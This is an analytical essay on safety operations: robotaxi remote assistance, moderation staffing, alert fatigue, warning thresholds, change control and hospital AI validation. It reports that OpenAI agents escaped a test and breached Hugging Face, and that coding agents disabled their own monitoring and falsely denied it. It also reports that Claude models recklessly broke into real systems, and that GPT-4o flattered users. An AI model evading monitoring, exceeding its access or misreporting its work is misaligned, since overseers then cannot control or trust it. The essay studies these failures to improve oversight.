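A company can also limit the number of cars that might need help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in a letter published alongside Aurora's that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. It has to act early, because a car already carrying a passenger may still need help. Missy Cummings called on the federal government in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over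 robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, stated that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer questions that the cars send, and the driving system can accept or reject their advice. They can't be driving the cars, because Waymo's figures give 11,760 agent hours a week for more than 400,000 rides, which is less than two minutes per ride.

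The ratio is not enough to tell how close the agents are to overload, which also depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their operators step in. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the frequency of requests and the ratio of operators to vehicles were confidential, but it gave the number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet, so outsiders can estimate *c* but not *a*.

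Waymo argued that the raw number of requests was not a useful measure of its driving system, since the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time and that it planned staffing using records broken down by city and time of day. Such records are a good guide to staffing for the Friday evening rush, but they are less useful for citywide blackouts because they contain few of them.

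Markey's report also criticised the location and qualifications of Waymo's agents. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local American road rules and leaves collisions and other complex emergencies to a team based entirely in the United States.

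Average one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the industry. Waymo's was about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its overseas ones. These delays matter a great deal for remote driving but much less for advice to a stationary car. In San Francisco the problem was the queue, where a request can wait for many minutes. Markey had asked for both the average and the worst-case time until a person responds, and a city preparing for an earthquake would need the worst case. Waymo answered that the average was "a matter of seconds" and did not give a worst case.

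### When the operator gives the wrong answer

Remote operators can give wrong answers even when there are enough of them to answer every request. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, injuring no one.

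Markey's office questioned whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had contributed to the error. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain it. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

The Austin case weakens the assurance every company gave Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, because human advice has the most influence when the automated system is least able to check it. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what its sensors had detected, so it had much less basis for overruling the reply.

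In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo pointed out that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and said it was confident its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. This is plausible, since five other vehicles, all apparently with human drivers, passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. But a proper comparison would need violations per encounter with a bus, which Waymo did not give.

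Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator was investigating whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. In the Austin case, the car did stop, but a person then gave it false information, which suggests one reason why a software fix might fall short.

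Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time, according to its letter. The two can conflict, because an agent who looks twice at a video image keeps the next car waiting. The company withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns. That is a sensible precaution, but during a surge it also leaves one fewer agent to handle requests.

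### Staff cuts at Twitter

The best figures on what happens when a company cuts safety staff come from Twitter, now X. Twitter used automated tools to detect hateful tweets, but people still had to judge reports from users. The company cut its staff sharply after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to obtain the figures and published them in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

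| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The second increase matters more because the company had no automated detection of hate in direct messages and relied entirely on user reports. All these figures come from the company. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* noted that several of the company's original answers had been incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant, and that the company later supplied corrections.

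Having fewer reviewers would slow responses, but reports also came in faster. X Corp. told eSafety that it received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the period before the purchase and 830,000 in the period after it. The second period was two months shorter, so the daily rate rose by about 23%, while the total number of employed and contract moderators fell by only 13%. The 224 engineers the company lost had maintained the tools that sort reports and catch abuse automatically, so their absence would affect the queue only indirectly, and probably later.

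The company also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which eSafety understood to be the Australian total. These included 194 that it had suspended for hateful conduct, and it gave none of the reinstated accounts extra scrutiny. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, called the combination of reinstatements and staff cuts "a bit of a perfect storm".

When such changes happen together in a queue, they add more delay than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example, cutting the team from 14 to 12 raises the mean wait from 0.4 to 2.2 minutes, and a 10% increase in alerts with the full team raises it to 1.0. When both happen, the mean wait is 6.9 minutes, whereas adding the two separate increases would give only 2.8. Because the harm from each change depends on the other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a delay came from the staff cuts, even with perfect data.

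Evidence on the harm to users is harder to interpret. For *X under Musk's leadership* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues collected English-language posts containing slurs and used an automated toxicity score to remove harmless ones. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand and judged 91 to be harmful. From Musk's purchase of the platform to June 2023, the weekly volume of hate speech was about 50% higher than before the purchase, while posts in general increased by 8%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%.

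Hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, when the safety staff were still in place, so staff cuts are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Users may have expected looser rules. Hickey and colleagues therefore declined to attribute the increase to any particular decision. Besides the staff cuts and the reinstatements, they mentioned an American election soon after the purchase and a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman, which coincided with a large spike in April 2023. In the same month, the company removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Reviewers following a looser policy will leave up more hateful posts, regardless of how many reviewers there are.

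The staffing cuts may still have helped keep hate speech high once it had risen. Response times are more direct evidence of the cuts' effect, but they also reflect the extra reports. A better test would compare languages or regions that lost reviewers at different times under the same policy, but X has not published the data needed to do this.

### Alert fatigue

In eSafety's figures, Twitter found breaches of its hateful conduct policy in only 0.86% of reports before the purchase and 0.75% afterwards. The company may have applied the policy too leniently, but when real problems are rare, it is normal for most reports to be false alarms. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. A detector that catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless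 ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real.

People who see mostly false alarms respond more slowly and dismiss alerts more readily, an effect known as *alert fatigue*. If 1% of alerts were real, a reviewer in the team of 14, where each person handles about four alerts an hour, would see a real problem roughly once in three shifts and would come to expect false alarms. In 2020, the sepsis alerts at Michigan's hospital became so frequent that the clinical AI committee turned them off.

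Improving a detector can lead an organisation to stop fewer problems if the extra alerts tire its reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of real problems and reviewers act correctly on 90% of those, so the organisation stops 81%. Its engineers then raise the detector's catch rate to 95%, but this doubles the number of alerts. If the reviewers, now hurried and bored, act correctly on only 80% of the real problems flagged, the organisation stops 76%. An organisation that measured only the detector would record this change as an improvement.

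Watching a system that almost never fails is even harder than sorting alerts. In 2018, for example, an Uber safety driver was looking away before a fatal test crash. Waymo avoids some of this difficulty by having agents respond to requests from its cars instead of watching them continuously. However, a car that has high confidence in a wrong decision will not send a request, so nobody may notice the error.

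In letters to Markey, companies described how they try to manage operators' tiredness. Tesla limits its remote operators to five days in a row, with about seven and a half hours of active work per shift, and uses software to detect inattention. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time, and the system passes their work to others. Tesla also audits randomly chosen help requests to check whether the operator took the right action. Unlike a count of closed alerts, audits measure attention directly, but they find a mistake only after the vehicle has acted on it.

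### How far automated review can replace people

Automated review reduces people's work by less than it reduces the number of alerts they receive. Suppose an AI reviewer handles 80% of the 60 alerts an hour and leaves 12. It will tend to settle the easy ones, so the rest might take 25 minutes each instead of 10. The load on human reviewers then falls from 10 hours of work per hour to 5, and keeping the average wait at about half a minute takes nine people instead of 14.

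The remaining reviewers are also more exposed to surges in work. Waymo has not disclosed the exact share of requests its cars resolve before an agent answers. If it were 90% on a normal day and 80% during a blackout, the number reaching agents would double even if the cars sent no more requests than usual. The more requests a system normally handles itself, the larger the proportional increase in human work when that share drops slightly. An organisation that cuts its team to match normal demand will have too few people when the automation is least reliable.

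Staff can respond more slowly when a system can stop itself safely. If a control pauses a research job overnight, an engineer can look at it the next morning, and the main loss is computing time. A car can't always stop safely. Waymo told Markey that its vehicles can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, yet in December many of them stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith wrote that a vehicle arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, one that still depends on a person being ready to step in, if it simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not.

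## Acting on warnings and controlling changes

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a cybersecurity tool, separate from OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors, raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On-call staff traced the alert to agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that were communicating in a way nobody had intended. The staff decided that the test did not need to stop. A month before the alert, another team had noticed similar behaviour and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

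A warning prevents harm only if somebody with authority receives it, decides what to do by a clear rule, acts and checks the result. In June the warning reached the right people and they made a decision, but that decision was the weak step, so faster paging would not have helped.

OpenAI has since tested its expanded monitoring on a recording of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a good result for detection, but staff had even more time to act after June's alert and let the test continue.

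### Who bears the burden of proof

Warnings are rarely conclusive when they arrive, so a lot depends on how an organisation acts without proof. Before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers who wanted a delay found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, by contrast, staff must pause unless they can show that a serious alert is false.

Suppose staff think a warning is real with probability *p*. A needless stop costs *D*, mostly in delay, and continuing when the warning is real costs *H*. If stopping prevents the harm, the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*D* and the expected cost of continuing is *pH*. Stopping is then the better choice when

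*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as a needless stop, staff should stop whenever its probability exceeds about 2%. But an engineer who has to prove the danger may need to be 90% sure before anyone acts. Staff will then wrongly carry on whenever the probability is between 2% and 90%, even if nobody has misjudged the evidence. About 49 in 50 stops will be needless when the probability is just above 2%, and the organisation can't punish the people who order them if it wants staff to keep following the rule.

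A high threshold for stopping a test is even harder to meet when the evidence is split between teams. Suppose that 1% of tests involve serious trouble, and that two independent signs are each ten times as likely to appear when there is trouble as when there isn't. One sign raises the probability of trouble to about 9%, and both together raise it to about 50%. Staff who required a probability of at least 50% before stopping would need to know about both signs. It is unclear whether the on-call staff in June knew what the other team had seen.

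For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. The company does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities at the level it calls High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who judge what is sufficient are therefore also responsible for the company's products and revenue. Somebody has to weigh safety against a company's other aims, but leaders who want a release can accept weaker evidence that the risks have been sufficiently minimised.

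In 2026 OpenAI accepted delays as a result of this approach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. In November OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

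A year earlier, OpenAI had placed the burden on the people with doubts. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran beforehand.

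| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | The users seemed to like the update |
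| Expert testers | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because it judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback used to train it. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well when users rate it, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem. The expert testers used a different method, so their unease deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

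OpenAI describes the decision as whether to withhold the update, despite good results, because of testers' subjective impressions alone. It released the update because the trial users had responded well. Under this framing, the testers' impressions had to outweigh the numbers to stop the release. If OpenAI had instead asked for evidence that the model was not sycophantic, nobody could have supplied any. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

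In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over its expert testers. In OpenAI's defence, a company that held back every update that made somebody uneasy might release very little. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't calculate how much weight their doubts about this one deserved. But a week's delay to write a sycophancy test would have done little harm, and when *D* is that small, even a weak warning justifies a pause.

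The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, and it ended about five days after the release began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

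OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even minor updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The commitment to block releases on qualitative evidence probably matters most, because a sycophancy test will detect only a problem that OpenAI already knows about.

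### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company that delays an update bears most of the loss itself, but mistakes in handling a warning about one of its users harm other people, whether the company acts on a false warning or fails to act on a real one.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

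In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to police. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reported that the chats described gun violence. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral. They closed the account but did not tell the police because they judged that the case fell short of the threshold, which CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quoted as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm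 to others".

OpenAI told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce, both to protect users' privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing. These are good reasons for a higher threshold than the one for pausing a training run. *D* here includes frightened families, and perhaps people in distress who stop confiding in anyone because they fear a report. But *H* includes deaths. The formula doesn't determine the ratio between *D* and *H*, which depends on how many false reports a society will accept to prevent one attack.

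The criteria for judging a case matter as much as the threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user who is planning violence may not mention all three of the target, the means and the timing. If dangerous users mentioned each of these half the time, independently, a rule that required all three would identify only one in eight of them. O'Leary said that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. By then, the company had been revising its protocol for several months. If the new criteria were already in force before the shooting, nobody seems to have applied them to accounts closed under the old ones. Any organisation could recheck its closed accounts in this way when it loosens a rule.

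Closing the account also had less effect than the reviewers may have assumed, because the attacker used a second one that OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to strengthen the detection system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence.

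Who made the decision in June 2025 is in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported victims' allegations that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that politics or public relations played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department, which both report to him, work to define the standards for referrals. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the community for not alerting police.

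Without the chats, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied a reasonable threshold or correctly applied a bad one. In October OpenAI went to court to challenge a provincial order to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In November McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) that the company also wanted the chat records to stay sealed.

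The lawsuits may determine whether such referrals remain a company's choice. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI has argued it should not have psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already let the company decide whether to share data with authorities to protect the public.

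OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, though it plans regular reports from early 2027. A higher count could result from better detection, looser criteria or an increase in violent users. To judge the referral threshold, readers would also need to know how many cases the reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found justified. OpenAI is taking a more cautious approach with teenagers, from whom ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent.

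### Changes that bypass review

OpenAI reviewed its GPT-4o update and wrongly approved it. Three weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok malfunctioned after someone bypassed review to change it. *Change control* is meant to prevent such bypasses. It is the set of rules on who may alter a running system, what review must come first, and how to reverse the change.

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. According to VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and promised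 additional checks on employees' edits.

If employees can skip a review, it works only as long as they all choose not to. An organisation can enforce the review by making the live system accept only versions that a second person has approved. xAI had reason to do this before the May incident, because it had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). After the May incident, it began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can now spot a bad edit, but probably only after Grok has started using it.

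Editing a prompt takes minutes and needs no retraining, so an edit can quickly cause a problem or fix one. OpenAI relied on such an edit on the Sunday night of the sycophancy episode, and several days of compulsory review would have left the flattering model in place for longer. One solution is an emergency procedure, in which one other person approves the change immediately and a full review follows. The organisation has to define emergencies narrowly, or staff will use the procedure to meet ordinary deadlines.

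Some harmful changes also pass review, or at least meet no objection. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The paper gives two examples of harmful changes to ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

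A rollback that takes 24 hours is useless at that speed. The organisation needs an automatic stop, or it can release the change to a small share of machines first and monitor them. But gradual release limits the damage only if staff are watching for the right thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, whose positive response did not reveal that the update had made the model more sycophantic.

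### AI agents that weakened their own monitoring

Change control becomes harder when AI agents make the changes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work (Reuters, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). One agent had been instructed not to send messages during a search, took this to include automatic safety alerts, and suppressed them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and later wrongly said that it had not. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguard and had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it.

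According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the monitor kept recording findings, but the alerts were suppressed and reached no one. Neither incident got the severity rating that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

OpenAI had no enforced rule that a safeguard stays in place unless someone with authority over it explicitly approves the change. Each agent therefore had to work out what its instructions allowed, and when in doubt, it chose the reading that let it finish the task. The employees who gave those instructions had asked for ordinary coding work and may not have had the authority to switch off monitoring. Under an approval rule, an agent cannot treat an instruction that does not mention a safeguard as permission to change it, and has to ask when it is unsure.

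The system that accepts changes has to enforce the approval rule, as it should have done for Grok's prompt, because telling agents about the rule is not enough. The agent that removed the monitor had instructions never to disable it, but it passed on a looser version when it delegated the job to another agent. Staff also need to inspect the running system, because when the employee in this case asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it gave a false answer.

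OpenAI has updated the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents' work to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but that general instruction evidently left too much room for interpretation. The company also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically terminate any work that does not meet this requirement. Whoever wants to run the work would then have to show that its monitoring is adequate.

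An automated reviewer can read every change, but it is also a model and may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agent it is checking. Human approval is practical if it applies only to changes that affect safeguards. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day and one in 1,000 affects a safeguard. People would have to examine ten changes a day, provided the system reliably identifies those ten.

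OpenAI does not yet know why the agents behaved this way. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the cause could be what the company calls "benign" over-persistence, meaning they were too determined to complete their tasks. OpenAI is also developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. An approval rule is worth having in either case, but the cause affects how much of this work a company should give to agents. Clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but would be a poor defence against a tendency to avoid oversight.

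### Staff understanding and the pace of AI

Even agents that follow every rule could weaken an organisation's safety work over time. *Lessons from External Review* describes how heavy reliance on AI could cause a company's safety infrastructure to deteriorate without the model intending it, leaving weaknesses that a later model might exploit. If agents write the monitoring code and other agents review it, fewer employees will know how it works. The person who has to approve a change may then have to rely mainly on the agent's own summary. The reviewers identified this risk by brainstorming possible routes to harm, but did not measure staff skills at any company. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how quickly it operates or how much it matters.

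The main argument for automating anyway is that people are too slow. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People could not inspect every token that a model produces. Knight Capital lost its $460 million in less than an hour, and OpenAI's August arrangement allowed a full hour between a first concern and a pause.

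This is a strong argument for automatic detection and automatic stops, but a much weaker one for automating decisions to alter a safeguard, which can usually wait until the next morning. People can make those decisions well only if they still do some of the underlying work themselves, which takes time that automation was supposed to save. OpenAI adopted a version of this compromise for its evaluations in April 2025. It built automated tests that could keep up with more frequent updates, and kept experts doing detailed investigations to make sure the tests measured the right things. Later that month, some of its expert testers sensed a problem with an update to GPT-4o that the automated tests had missed, but the company released the update anyway.

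## When developer, deployer and supplier each hold part of the safety work

OpenAI built, tested and ran GPT-4o and could withdraw it, so when an update made the model flatter users, one company had everything it needed to notice and repair the fault. Most organisations that use AI depend on others for some of this work. A hospital may buy a program from a software firm, which built it on a model from a large developer and paid a contractor to test it.

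The developer can change the model. It knows when a new version is coming and how that version did in tests, but little about the wards where people will use it. The hospital knows its patients and which alerts its nurses have stopped reading, but it can't retrain the model and may not be able to inspect it. The software firm writes the instructions and filters that turn the model into a product. The contractor knows its own test equipment and relies on its client to explain what the test is for.

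Most safety functions depend on more than one of these organisations. The developer can filter out requests for weapons, but only the hospital can tell that a suggested dose is wrong for its newborn unit. Only the developer can restore an earlier model, and until it does, the hospital's one option is to switch the program off and work without it. Finding the cause of an incident may require records from all four organisations.

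Organisations that share safety work miss some of it when each thinks another is doing a task, when one makes a change without telling the rest, or when the people who need to know about an incident hear late or not at all.

### Anthropic's tests and the open internet connection

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these tests and supplied their environment, while Anthropic supplied the instructions to the model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations and, in the most serious case, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

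Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the connection. Its instructions to the model contained a factual claim about another company's network, which somebody needed to check before each test. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet, or live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also wrote that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

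The lapse happened during a security drive in which Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company overlooked evaluations in this drive, especially those that outside companies hosted. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. It relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which another company controlled in these tests.

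The organisations whose systems Claude entered had no part in the arrangement, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It identified three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Its search of 141,006 test runs had missed some records, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for a planned independent investigation by METR.

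The open connection only partly explains the incidents. In July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September after finding that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The detailed account comes only from Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Irregular said that its own investigation was continuing. Anthropic's posts do not explain who each company thought would close the connection.

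Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If both companies do this, they will sometimes check the same connection twice, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with a break-in. Anthropic now also asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run live so they can end it if the model goes beyond those limits. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place.

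### A hospital tool that changes after validation

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Its analysts test version 1 on the hospital's past patients and find that it catches 70% of those who deteriorated. A year later, the vendor includes version 2 in a routine software update. Version 2 is better on average across the vendor's customers, but at this hospital it catches only 55%. The vendor tested version 2 before releasing it, but nobody has tested it on this hospital's patients.

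| Who might notice | What they could see | What they need | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and doctors | More false alarms, or a patient the tool missed | A place to report problems and someone who reads the reports | Nobody sees an alert that never appears |
| Hospital IT staff | A new version number | Release notes and time to read them | The notes may not mention accuracy |
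| Hospital data analysts | A change in the share of patients flagged, and later in the share caught | Stored scores, patients' outcomes, clinicians to check records | Many small hospitals may have no such analyst |
| The vendor | A fall across many hospitals | Outcomes that hospitals send back | A good average can hide one bad site |
| An outside tester | A difference between versions on the same patients | Both versions and a new contract | The hospital may have paid for one test only |

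The size of the hospital limits what its analysts can detect. If the catch rate falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of deteriorating patients they need to observe is roughly

*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a fall from 70% to 55%, *n* is about 77. A hospital with 40 such patients a month would need two months, and a rural hospital with four a month would need 19 months.

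The 77 patients who deteriorated must include some the tool missed, so somebody has to check all the patients it didn't flag. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the analysts need about 1,540 hospital stays. They can check these quickly if the records already contain a clear outcome, such as a transfer to intensive care. If a clinician has to read every chart, at five minutes each, the review takes about 128 hours.

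A vendor with 100 hospitals that average 20 such patients a month would see 77 in just over a day. But in this example the average has improved, so the vendor would have to check each hospital separately, and would wait the same 19 months for enough patients from the rural one.

Advance notice avoids much of this problem. If the vendor announces version 2 a month ahead and supplies a test copy, the hospital can test it on the same past patients' records it used for version 1. Even the rural hospital can then use several years of records instead of waiting for new cases. The test will not reveal problems that arise only in live use, but it would probably have caught this one.

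### How many hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one group of patients.

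The newer figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) are better. They come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, when 71% of hospitals had predictive AI. Of these hospitals, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. For all or most models, the shares were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, which is probably the fairer comparison with Nong's figures. After introducing their models, 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of them, which could catch a faulty version 2.

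| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | For bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of multi-hospital systems | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customers of the largest records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

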